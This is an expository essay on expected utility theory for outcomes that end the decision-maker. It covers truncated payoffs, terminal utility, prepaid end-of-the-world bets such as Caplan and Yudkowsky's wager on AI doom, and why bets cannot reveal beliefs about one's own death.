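# Expected utility when the bad outcome ends the decision-maker

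## Expected utility and outcomes that end the chooser

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between acts whose results are uncertain. For each act, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. In most textbook cases, the chooser survives to experience the result, such as a wet coat or a lost bet. In other cases, the chooser may die or the world may end. Such cases arise when people bet on a nuclear war, forecast human extinction, save for a distant retirement or take a dangerous job.

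A *terminal outcome* is one in which the chooser no longer exists to receive or observe anything. It affects the expected utility calculation in two ways, which are easy to confuse. First, gains and losses that would arrive only after it are *truncated payoffs*, which are worth nothing to the chooser, whatever their size. Second, the terminal outcome itself has some value to the chooser now, usually far below that of staying alive. Whether this value affects the choice depends mainly on whether the choice changes the risk of the terminal outcome.

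### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility theory using the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

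Taking the umbrella and leaving it are the *acts*. Rain and no rain are the *states*, features of the world that the walker does not control. An act and a state together produce an *outcome*, and the number beside each outcome is its *utility*, which measures how the walker ranks it against the others and by how much. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, against a certain 5 for taking it, so the walker should take it. In general:

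EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of Pₐ(o) × U(o)

Here Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser does a. The subscript matters when death is a possible outcome, because the act can change the probability of dying. The statistician Leonard Savage computed Pₐ(o) by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which a leads to o. The chooser can't control which state occurs, but the choice of act determines which states lead to death. For example, a pedestrian can't control whether a car is about to come round the corner, but the car will kill them only if they step off the kerb.

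*Expected value* is the same sum with money in place of utility, and the two can lead to different choices. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, a lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man does well to buy it for 9,000, but a pauper does not. Each further ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has, so the 9,000 the pauper would give up matter far more to him than the possible gain.

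### What is free and what is fixed on a utility scale

Utility numbers come from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because the preferences fix only the ratios of the differences between them. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

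The order of the outcomes alone doesn't determine which choice has the higher expected utility. If the walker's utilities for being wet, encumbered and free were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The result changes because being dry but encumbered is now only a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway.

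It follows that assigning death a utility of zero doesn't show how bad death is. It only sets the zero point of the scale, and it is uninformative until some other outcome has a number too. As with Bangkok, the gambles a person would accept determine where death falls on the scale. This presupposes an axiom called Continuity, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive the expected utility rule from conditions on preference. Continuity implies that a person would risk any outcome, however bad, for even a modest gain if the chance of the bad outcome were small enough. Many people say that they would accept no chance of dying for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. If the reply is right, death has a finite utility for them, but the example doesn't establish how low that utility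 is.

### A bet that pays when the world ends

Suppose someone gives the world a 20% chance of ending this year. A friend offers a bet: the bettor receives $900 if the world ends and pays $100 if it does not. On paper the expected value is

0.2 × $900 − 0.8 × $100 = $180 − $80 = +$100.

The bettor can never spend the $900, so the value to the bettor is

0.2 × $0 − 0.8 × $100 = −$80.

Dollars stand in for utilities here, which makes little difference with sums this small. A bigger prize does not make the bet worth taking. With a $9 million prize, the nominal expected value is close to $1.8 million, but the expected value to the bettor is still −$80. Greater confidence that the end will come does not help either, since a bettor who is 99% sure of it still expects to lose $1 and gain nothing.

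The economist Garett Jones pointed out on Econlib (2012) that if prophets of doom are right, nobody is left to reward them. He proposed paying the prophet in advance and having the prophet repay the money with interest if the world survives. The truncation of payoffs depends only on the recipient being gone. Bryan Caplan, who took the optimist's side of such a prepaid bet, wrote on Econlib (2017) that he could not collect after the end of the world, whatever its cause, so he would have offered the same odds against an end from any cause.

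The $0 in the second calculation means that the end of the world is exactly as bad for the bettor with $900 owing as without it. The bet is worth −$80 even if the bettor regards both outcomes with horror.

### The formula with a term for death

To keep the badness of the end apart from the worth of the prize, give each its own place:

EU(a) = (1 − p)·u(a) + p·D

Here p is the probability of the terminal outcome, and u(a) is the average utility of act a's possible outcomes if the chooser survives. D is the *terminal utility*, the utility the chooser now assigns to the terminal outcome. Nobody experiences D, so it reflects the preferences of a living person looking ahead.

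Economists who study safety have long used this form. In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, Rosen (1988) applied it to a person with no heirs and no altruism, and gave death a constant utility, reasoning that it is meaningless to speak of a dead person's consumption. Such utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the same $900 is worth something if the person lives and nothing if they die.

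**When no act changes p or D.** Compare two acts, a and b, that leave the risk and the terminal utility where they were. The term p·D appears in both sums and cancels:

EU(a) − EU(b) = (1 − p)·[u(a) − u(b)]

As long as p is below 1, which act has the higher expected utility depends only on which is better if the chooser survives, because the chance of catastrophe shrinks every difference between acts by the same factor. In the bet above, accepting beats declining only if being $100 poorer in a surviving world is better than not being $100 poorer, whatever the value of D. This follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, under which a component that two gambles share with the same probability has no bearing on the choice between them. Savage defined a related notion, the *null event*, as an event given which the agent is indifferent between all acts. He meant it to pick out events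 that the agent is certain will not occur, but for a bettor who cares only about their own spending, the end of the world also meets the definition, even if its probability is 20%.

Both conditions have to hold, and the one on D is more easily broken than it looks. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) make the death term a function of wealth rather than a constant, because it covers both what the person leaves to others and what the person consumes in the part of the period before dying. An act that brings money forward therefore improves the outcome in which the person dies, since some of the money can be spent first. This is why being paid in advance helps Jones's prophet and being paid afterwards does not. Similarly, someone who puts off spending may not live to do it, so in Rosen's model the risk of death works like extra impatience. The cancellation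 therefore applies to choices between acts whose payoffs all come after the danger has passed, but not to a choice between spending now and spending later.

**When an act changes p.** Now each act has its own probability of death and p·D no longer cancels. Take a cautious act with utility 10 on survival and a 20% risk of death, and a bold act with utility 12 on survival and a 30% risk. The numbers are invented, and only D varies:

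| Terminal utility D | Cautious: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × D | Bold: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × D | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 9.9 | bold |
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.4 | bold |
| −4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | tie |
| −10 | 6.0 | 5.4 | cautious |

Had both acts carried the same 20% risk, the bold one would have won by 1.6 in every row. With different risks, everything turns on how far D lies below the utility of surviving. Written out, the bold act is better when

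0.7 × (12 − D) > 0.8 × (10 − D),

so that D enters only through its distance from the two survival utilities. Rosen makes the point in general: one may subtract D from every utility and call death zero, and the ordering of life-and-death gambles stays exactly as it was, so long as the subtraction applies in every state.

Mistakes come from ignoring the proviso. In the last row, adding 10 throughout turns the survival utilities into 20 and 22 and D into 0. The cautious act then scores 16 and the bold one 15.4, so caution still wins. Resetting D to 0 while leaving the 10 and the 12 alone would describe a person who minds death much less, though it would look like the same harmless change of scale. The bold act would then score higher.

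Background risk, which had no bearing on the choice between two bets, can greatly affect how much a person would pay for safety in this second case. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt show that, on the usual assumptions, the higher a person's existing risk of death, the more they would pay for a given small reduction in it. Economists call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Money is mostly useful to the living, so someone who will probably die gives up little by spending it on a better chance of survival.

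### What "truncated downside" can mean

People who say that a catastrophe truncates the downside may be making any of three claims, and only some of them support taking the gamble.

One is the claim about payoffs lost with the recipient, as in the $900 bet. It applies to debts as well as prizes, since a loan that falls due after the end costs the borrower nothing in that branch. It holds only if nobody the chooser cares about is left to collect, so a private death differs from the end of the world. Suppose the 20% is the bettor's own risk of dying, and the friend will pay the $900 to the bettor's children. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt model such a person by valuing each dollar left behind at a fraction β of a dollar in hand. The bet is then worth 0.2 × β × $900 − $80, which is positive once β exceeds about 0.44 and equals $10 when β is one half. This is roughly life insurance, which many people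 buy. If the 20% is instead the risk of the world ending, the children would be gone too, and the bet is again worth −$80.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, make a similar distinction in a model of how people discount the future. In it, people can partially or fully hedge against individual mortality by having children, but the risk of human extinction remains in the discount rate whatever they do.

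Another claim is that a chooser who dies loses no more than their own life. Someone who stakes a house and a pension on a venture that kills them does not also suffer the loss of the house, so the fatal branch contributes D to the formula and nothing worse. The loss can still be large. In the last row of the table it is 20 units or more, which is enough to reverse the decision, whereas a lost prize counts as zero. Death also need not be the worst outcome. Rosen allows for people who would rather be dead than live below some minimum of consumption, and for them surviving in ruin ranks below D.

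The remaining claim, that the catastrophe also cuts off the losses of other people, is false. If a venture kills the chooser and a million bystanders, the bystanders still lose their lives in full, whatever the chooser's utility scale. The scale determines whether those losses enter the chooser's calculation, and expected utility theory allows them to be included or left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theory does not require selfish preferences, and mentions a person who would sacrifice his own life rather than let his child die. Such a person has no single D for every outcome in which he dies, because he ranks dying while the child lives well above dying along with the child, and may rank the death of everyone lower still. A chooser who cares about nobody else gives all of these outcomes the same D, and will accept the same risk of killing everyone as of killing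 only themselves.

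## Prepaid bets on the end of the world

Garett Jones proposed on Econlib that prophets of doom be paid in advance. Under the terms he suggested, a pessimist who expects a catastrophe takes $1 today from an optimist who does not. If the world is still going twelve years later, the pessimist pays back $2, or perhaps $4 if the promise has no collateral. Jones called this an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine.

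The optimist expects to be around to collect, and so sees the bet as a loan at roughly the normal rate of return. Readers of Jones's post pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, had proposed much the same bet. One suspected that the idea was folklore among economists. Yudkowsky later took such a bet himself.

### The 2017 bet and the break-even belief

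Bryan Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must pay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if someone deliberately ended the world with an AI they controlled, though he would probably be unable to collect. The debt passes to heirs on both sides, but Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless they inherited more than $200 from him.

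Such a deal pays for the pessimist only if p, their probability that the world ends before the repayment date, is high enough. The pessimist receives a sum X now and owes k times X in T years, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is r.

A payment of kX in T years costs kX / (1+r)^T in today's money, since that is the sum which would grow to kX at the going rate. The pessimist expects to make the payment only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − p. The bet is therefore worth taking when

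X > (1 − p) × kX / (1+r)^T.

The stake X cancels, and rearranging gives the break-even belief:

p > 1 − (1+r)^T / k

For the 2017 bet, k is 2 and T is 13.

| Real interest rate | Growth of $1 over 13 years | The pessimist gains if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | 50% |
| 2% | $1.29 | 35% |
| 4% | $1.67 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $2.01 | about 0% |

Accepting a "double or nothing" bet implies a belief that doom is at least 50% likely only if money earns no interest. At 5.5%, $100 doubles in thirteen years, so a person with no fear of AI could take Caplan's $100, invest it, repay $200 and break even. This is why Caplan said he was mainly betting on real interest rates staying below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, though still far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

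The probability of doom matters even less on Caplan's side of the deal. Suppose he would otherwise have kept the $100 in a fund. If the world ends, he loses the $100 either way. If it survives, he has $200 instead of whatever the fund would have paid. His own p doesn't affect his choice, for the same reason that the risk of catastrophe didn't affect the choice between ordinary bets in the previous section. Even someone who thought doom 90% likely could sensibly take Caplan's side, as long as they used money they didn't plan to spend before 2030.

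### The later bets

Greg Colbourn has since taken the pessimist's side in at least three deals. He is an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The largest deal was with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had grown sceptical of spending on existential risk and wanted more money for animal welfare. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) guesses that the annual risk of human extinction is one in ten million. Colbourn had told him that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, not to Colbourn. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he picks, €20,000 plus inflation the following month. His current choice is The Humane League, an animal charity. Despite the title, the bet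 covers extinction from any cause, because the repayment condition doesn't mention AI.

A smaller deal followed in March 2025. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for two later payments from Colbourn, each due only if more than a billion humans are alive. The first payment was due in July 2026, when the population was far above that number.

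Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the 2017 bet with him until Colbourn (whose name he spells "Colburn") accepted the same terms for $250.

The last two columns below follow from the terms of each bet. The implied interest is the rate at which an ordinary loan would cost the pessimist as much as the bet.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Due if the world survives, plus inflation | Implied real interest per year | Break-even p at 2% real interest |
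|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 to Yudkowsky | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, June 2024 | €10,000 to PauseAI | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| bruce and Colbourn, March 2025 | $5,000 to PauseAI US | $3,125 in July 2026, $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 30% (same p for both dates) |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 to Colbourn | $500 in January 2030 | 19% or more | 46% |

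Caplan calls his second bet a much better deal for him, since he doubles his money in under four years instead of twelve. (The dates of the first bet make it thirteen, which also fits his 5.5%.) He adds that AI doomers should think the opposite, because AI has developed faster since 2017 than most people expected. But at 2% interest, the 2017 bet was worth taking for a pessimist who saw a risk of about 3% a year, while the 2026 bet is worth taking only if the perceived risk is 14% a year or more. Someone could therefore have become much more frightened of AI since 2017 and still be right to prefer the old terms.

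Colbourn's own beliefs justified his bet with Grilo if we count interest. He put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. Grilo calculated that receiving €10,000 now with an even chance of losing €20,000 later has an expected value of zero. He also noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose a little. This calculation leaves out interest. At the 5% real return that Grilo assumed for his own investments, Colbourn would break even with a 40% chance of never repaying, which is lower than his estimate.

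### Default and collateral

Jones thought the pessimist's real obstacle was trustworthiness, because a person who is sure the world will end has every reason to spend everything beforehand and will be broke if it doesn't. One commenter on Grilo's post went further, arguing that if you think the world is almost certainly doomed and that money might help save it, it would be crazy not to spend it all and worry about your reputation later, if the world survives. On that view, nobody pessimistic enough to want the bet can accept it in good faith.

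Colbourn answered that he put the probability of doom at perhaps 60%, which left a substantial chance that he would survive and have to live with a bad reputation, and that he valued his reputation above the sums at stake. This reply works for him but would not work for someone who put the probability at 99%, who would have the most to gain from the bet.

The optimist can also account for the risk of default. Grilo estimated that €1 would grow to about €1.20 in stocks by the repayment date, while Colbourn promised €2, so to match stocks he needed to receive only 60% of what he was due. He expected about 90% of the possible benefit, partly because he took Colbourn's altruistic motive as a sign that Colbourn would pay. Jones's two prices fit the same arithmetic, since a lender who is content with a certain $2 should be equally content with a 50% chance of $4.

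Collateral would remove the worry, but it usually removes the pessimist's gain as well. Take the 2017 terms at 2% interest. To guarantee $200 in 2030, the pessimist has to lock up about $155 in 2017. Suppose they have exactly that much in savings:

- With the bet, they receive $100 and spend it, while the $155 sits in the locked account. If the world survives, the account has grown to $200, which goes to the optimist, and they have nothing left.
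- Without the bet, they spend $100 of their own savings and leave the other $55 invested. If the world survives, they have about $71.

If the world ends, the person offered the locked bet will have had $100 to spend whether they accepted or refused. Refusing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so no belief about the end of the world can make the bet attractive. Yudkowsky himself raised this objection with Colbourn, and two of Grilo's commenters agreed with him.

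The example assumes that the collateral is cash the pessimist could have spent. A house is different because, as one of Jones's readers noted, someone awaiting the apocalypse needs somewhere to live, and a mortgage leaves them with both the house and the money. A commenter on Grilo's post offered to bet up to $10,000 if it was secured by a building or something similar. Colbourn owned a rental house, but he had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that the courts would not enforce such a contract. Automated cryptocurrency contracts would have required him to lock up far more than the debt, in case the price fell. With his published gift deed, bruce tried to get round the legal problem by turning the wager into a conditional promise to give, but he warned that this didn't guarantee enforcement.

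### Why not just borrow?

An ordinary loan also goes unpaid if everyone is dead, so Caplan's $100 is in effect a thirteen-year loan at 5.5% above inflation, with nothing due until the end of the term, and Grilo's €10,000 is a loan at 21%. Jones's readers quickly noticed this. One said that the prophet of doom needs no special policy, "just" a debt with a long enough term. Another recommended a large mortgage on remote rural land, with the principal due at the end of the term, and wondered why survivalists weren't deeper in debt.

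Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn in particular could do strictly better by borrowing the 10,000, giving it to PauseAI and paying back around 15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral if the other party failed.

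The interest rates don't justify the bet. Even at 15% throughout, a debt would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between June 2024 and January 2028, less than the factor of 2 plus inflation under the deal with Grilo. The danger to his collateral is a better reason for the bet, though it is hard to say how much avoiding that danger was worth.

Grilo argued more generally that a cheaper loan is a reason to take the loan first, not to refuse the bet. Someone who gains from borrowing at 10% should keep borrowing until the next loan is as expensive as the bet, and then take both. This seems right, but it assumes that the pessimist still has good uses for the money after all that borrowing. It also gives no reason to bet to someone with ample savings, who can spend those and lose only the return they would have earned.

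Caplan uses the borrowing objection to accuse AI doomers of not taking their own view seriously. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would borrow if they were serious.

### What money is worth before the end

The break-even formula assumes that, interest aside, a dollar spent before the end does as much good as a dollar repaid after it. For $100 this is harmless. For someone who borrows several years' income it is not, because they have to get through it quickly on things they want less and less, and if the world survives they repay it out of a poorer life. Write m for the worth of a dollar spent early compared with a dollar repaid later, after allowing for interest. The condition becomes

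p > 1 − m × (1+r)^T / k.

On the 2017 terms at 2% interest, lowering m from 1 to 0.7 raises the break-even belief from 35% to 55%, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the belief to 68%. So a person who puts doom at 50% might take $100 from Caplan and refuse $100,000 at the same odds without being inconsistent. This is a fair defence of most pessimists against Caplan's accusation, but a much weaker one for somebody at 95%, who could refuse only if early money were worth less than 8 cents on the dollar.

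Colbourn's main reason for betting moves m in the opposite direction. He said he wanted to make doom less likely, and that a given sum in PauseAI's hands now was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. If m is above 2, the break-even belief for the Grilo bet falls below zero, and Colbourn gains even if he is certain to repay. Evaluating an act that lowers p also requires counting how bad the end itself would be, which cancels out of a simple bet. One commenter could not see why anybody would agree to a "sure-loss situation". Another replied that if the money turned out to be decisive, it would be worth far more to Colbourn than the repayment.

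That explains why he wanted PauseAI to have €10,000 in 2024, but not why he wanted to raise it at 21% when he had investments he could sell. He said he expected those investments to more than double by the repayment date if humanity survived. If that return replaces ordinary interest in the formula, the break-even belief is again zero or less. Another commenter had already claimed that such bets make sense only for people who will spend all their money before the debt falls due, or are betting on high returns to capital, "not really on doom". Caplan had said nearly the same about his own side of the 2017 bet.

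Colbourn also wanted to show that he meant what he said about the risk, and to challenge people who dismissed it to back their view with money too. He would rather have bet against an "e/acc", someone who wants AI development to speed up, than against a fellow effective altruist. A costly bet can separate people who believe in the risk from people who only claim to. If the €10,000 to PauseAI counts as a full benefit to the bettor and interest is 5%, a person who thought the risk was nil would expect to lose about €6,700 in 2024 money, while a person who put it at 50% would expect to gain about €1,600. But a campaigner who valued the publicity at more than €6,700 would take the bet even with no fear of AI. One commenter made roughly this objection, saying that when people take financially bad bets for the sake of their cause, bets in general become worse evidence of what people think.

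Yudkowsky gave an odder motive in 2017. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit the "amazing bet-winning abilities" of Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, to that end. This motive doesn't imply that Yudkowsky valued $100 in hand more than an uncertain debt of $200, so we can't infer from it how likely he thought the end of the world was.

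### What a refusal shows

Rearranging the formula gives (1+r)^T / (1 − p) as the most a pessimist should agree to repay for each dollar received. Over thirteen years at 2% interest, with m again equal to 1, that is $1.44 for someone who puts the probability of doom at 10%, $2.59 at 50% and about $129 at 99%.

Caplan asked for $2 back for every $1 he paid up front. A person who thought in 2017 that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 held an alarming view but was still right to turn him down. On the 2026 terms, the same 10% justifies repaying only about $1.20. Refusal therefore shows, at most, that a person's probability is below the break-even belief for the terms on offer. It may not show even that, since the person may have savings, a cheaper loan, little use for extra cash or a dislike of owing money. But someone who claims near-certainty and still turns down an unsecured $100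 now for $200 later has something to explain.

People with that degree of certainty have faced a similar choice and chosen as the formula predicts. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) studied followers of the Christian broadcaster Harold Camping, who taught that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. In the two weeks before that date, the researchers offered them $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. The researchers supplied all the money, so nobody had a debt to default on or collateral to post. Of 23 followers, 22 would not give up the $5 for any sum below $500. Among 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who share much of the theology but reject the setting of dates, the median person wanted $7 to wait.

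Augenblick and colleagues then made the same break-even calculation with different numbers. They took the Adventists' $7 as the normal price of waiting for $5, which gives a growth factor of 1.4. The followers' $500 was 100 times the $5. That gives p = 1 − 1.4/100, or 98.6%, as a lower bound on the typical follower's belief in the prophecy. The sample was small and the stakes were low, but the gap between the groups is far too wide for ordinary impatience to explain. By the same arithmetic, a follower who gave the prophecy an even chance would have asked for only $14.

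## Why bets do not reveal beliefs about one's own end

Augenblick and colleagues could infer what Camping's followers believed because the followers could spend the $5 before Judgment Day. The usual way to measure a belief is a bet that pays out only after the event has happened or failed to happen. Such bets can be badly misleading for beliefs about one's own death or the end of the world, because the method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the bettor whatever happens.

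### Reading probabilities off bets

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the method to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defined a person's probability for an event as a betting quotient. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains has a 30% probability for rain. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a person's prices are coherent only if they obey the ordinary laws of probability. For example, someone who paid 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 50 cents for one on no rain would lose 10 cents whatever the weather.

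This works if money measures what a prize is worth. Savage wanted to drop that restriction and derive both utilities and probabilities from a person's choices. He started by asking whether someone would rather have $100 if event E happens or $100 if event F happens. Someone who picks E presumably thinks E is more likely. We can put a number on that belief by comparing E with draws from an urn. If a person doesn't mind whether the $100 depends on rain or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls among 100, they give rain a probability of 30%.

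These comparisons are trustworthy only if two of Savage's postulates hold. The third implies that a person who prefers $100 to nothing still prefers it given any event that makes a difference to their choices. Under the fourth, the size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that the fourth postulate requires a person's attitude to risk to be the same in every state. This is convenient for measurement but isn't a requirement of rationality, since a person can rationally become more careful with money after a misfortune.

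Economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. This state-dependent utility causes little trouble when the probabilities come from another source, such as mortality tables, but it becomes a problem when both the probabilities and the utilities have to be inferred from the person's bets.

### Aumann's husband

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a private letter to Savage, and Jacques Drèze published their exchange sixteen years later (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). In the example, a man's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli's version calls the man Mr. Smith and adds that he may be a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has good reason to want his opinion before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to work out his opinion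 from his bets.

Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. In all of them, a prize of $x has utility x if she lives.

| Mr. Smith, if his wife dies | Utility of $x if she dies | His actual belief that she will die | Belief inferred from his bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: he gives up ambitious projects | √x | 50% | changes with the size of the prize |
| Ascetic: he would rather not have money | −x | 33% | less likely than an impossible event |
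| Devastated: nothing matters to him | the same for every x | 50% | 0% |
| Downhearted: he enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 50% | 33% |

The cautious husband's bets contradict one another. Suppose he must choose between two bets with the same prize. One pays if his wife dies. The other pays if she lives and a one-in-five raffle also comes up, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that both happen. With a prize of $100, the raffle bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death only 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he takes the raffle bet. With a prize of $9, the raffle bet is worth 0.9 and the bet on her death 1.5, so he switches. His choices violate the fourth postulate, so the decision theorist can at least see that something is wrong.

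The ascetic husband would rather have a dollar if pigs fly than a dollar if his wife dies, because he doesn't want the money once she is gone. Read as a statement of belief, this preference would mean that he thinks pigs are more likely to fly than his wife is to die, which makes no sense. The preference also violates the third postulate.

Suppose the devastated husband can have $100 if his wife dies, or $100 if someone draws the one red ball from an urn of a million. He takes the urn, since the red ball might be drawn and his wife might live, and then he could enjoy the money. He would choose the urn however small the chance of drawing red, so the method assigns her death a probability of zero. Yet his choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and no further bet will expose the error, because a man who was certain that his wife would live would bet the same way. If Mrs. Smith relies on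 the result, she will go into the operation believing that her husband, the surgeon, sees no risk, when he thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

Her death is a null event for him in the sense given earlier, because no payoff that depends on it affects his choices. Baccelli calls an event *cognitively null* if the person thinks it has no chance of occurring, and *conatively null* if the person thinks it may occur but would not care about any prize if it did. Savage treats every null event as cognitively null, but we can't tell from bets alone which kind an event is.

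### One's own death

A person who bets on their own death is in the same position as the devastated husband. He would be alive to collect the $100 but wouldn't want it, while a dead bettor couldn't want anything, but in both cases the prize makes no difference to utility after the event. Suppose someone with no heirs puts their chance of dying this year at 50%. They will pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if they die. If the bet is settled at the end of the year, they will pay anything up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if they live, because losing the ticket's price matters to them only if they are alive. The two prices add up to $1, so no bookmaker can exploit them. Under the betting definition, this person is therefore coherent and certain of surviving, even though they put their chance of dying at 50%.

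The bets are equally silent on how much the person minds dying, since the terminal utility D cancels out of them.

Bets can still show what a person believes about the worlds in which they survive. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that the world ends this year, a 30% chance that it survives and shares rise, and a 20% chance that it survives and shares fall. At small stakes, the investor will bet on shares as if a rise had a 60% chance and a fall 40%, which are the investor's probabilities given survival. Baccelli gives the general rule that a person's choices are compatible with any probability we assign to a null event, provided the probabilities of the other events keep the same ratios. The bets therefore reveal only the 60 to 40 ratio, and they would be the same if the investor thought the chance of the world ending was zero or 99%.

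### One set of bets, many beliefs

Bets can misrepresent a person's beliefs even if that person would still care about money after the event. The downhearted husband would care about money after his wife's death, and he satisfies all of Savage's postulates, but his bets still do not reveal how likely he thinks her death is. This case has had less attention than the others, though Baccelli cites a 1990 discussion by the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane as one of the exceptions.

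The algebra is short. In an expected utility sum, the probability of a state s only ever appears multiplied by the utility of a prize in that state:

π(s) × u(x, s)

Here π(s) is the probability of s, and u(x, s) is the utility of prize x if s occurs. Choose any positive number a(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it and divide the state's utilities by it:

[π(s) × a(s)] × [u(x, s) / a(s)] = π(s) × u(x, s)

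The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total fixes that without changing the order of any two bets. The result is a different pair of beliefs and utilities that leads to exactly the same choices. Savage proved that one of these pairs has utilities that don't depend on the state, but he didn't prove that this pair describes the person.

Three men who would make the same bets on the operation might have these beliefs:

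| Belief that she will die | Worth of a dollar if she dies, relative to if she lives | Odds of dying × relative worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 33% | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.11 × 4.5 = 0.5 |

The man in the last row might depend on his wife's income and badly need the money if she died. Each of the three men will risk up to $50 to win $100 if his wife dies, losing the stake if she lives. Under Savage's method, all three get the description that fits the man in the middle row.

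According to Baccelli, an observer can safely infer only that a person gives some chance to any event that affects their choices. If a man pays a cent for a ticket that pays out if he dies, he thinks he might die. We can't conclude from his bets that he thinks one event more likely than another.

### How far the odds shift

The size of the error is easy to work out when money after the event is worth a fixed fraction λ of its normal value. Suppose a person wins b dollars if the event happens and loses c dollars if it doesn't, and believes that the event has probability p. With small stakes, they are just willing to bet when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

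p × λ × b = (1 − p) × c

Rearranging gives the odds at which they will bet:

c / b = λ × p / (1 − p)

The observer takes c/b to be the person's odds on the event, but it is really λ times those odds. Turned back into a probability, the belief that the bets seem to reveal is

λp / (λp + 1 − p)

With p = 50% and λ = ½, this comes to 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%, as in the downhearted husband's case.

| True belief | Revealed if λ = 1 | Revealed if λ = 0.5 | Revealed if λ = 0.1 | Revealed if λ = 0 |
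|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 0% |

If λ is above zero, a strong enough belief in one's own end still affects a person's bets. At λ = 0 the belief has no effect at any strength, so someone who is 99% sure of their own end bets the same way as someone who doesn't believe in it at all.

Inferring beliefs from bets can therefore produce different errors for the bettor's own death and for the end of the world. The parent in the earlier example, who values a dollar left to the children at half a dollar in hand, might put both risks at 20%. An observer who took the parent's bets at face value would infer a belief of 11% for the parent's own death, where λ is ½, and 0% for the end of the world, where λ is zero.

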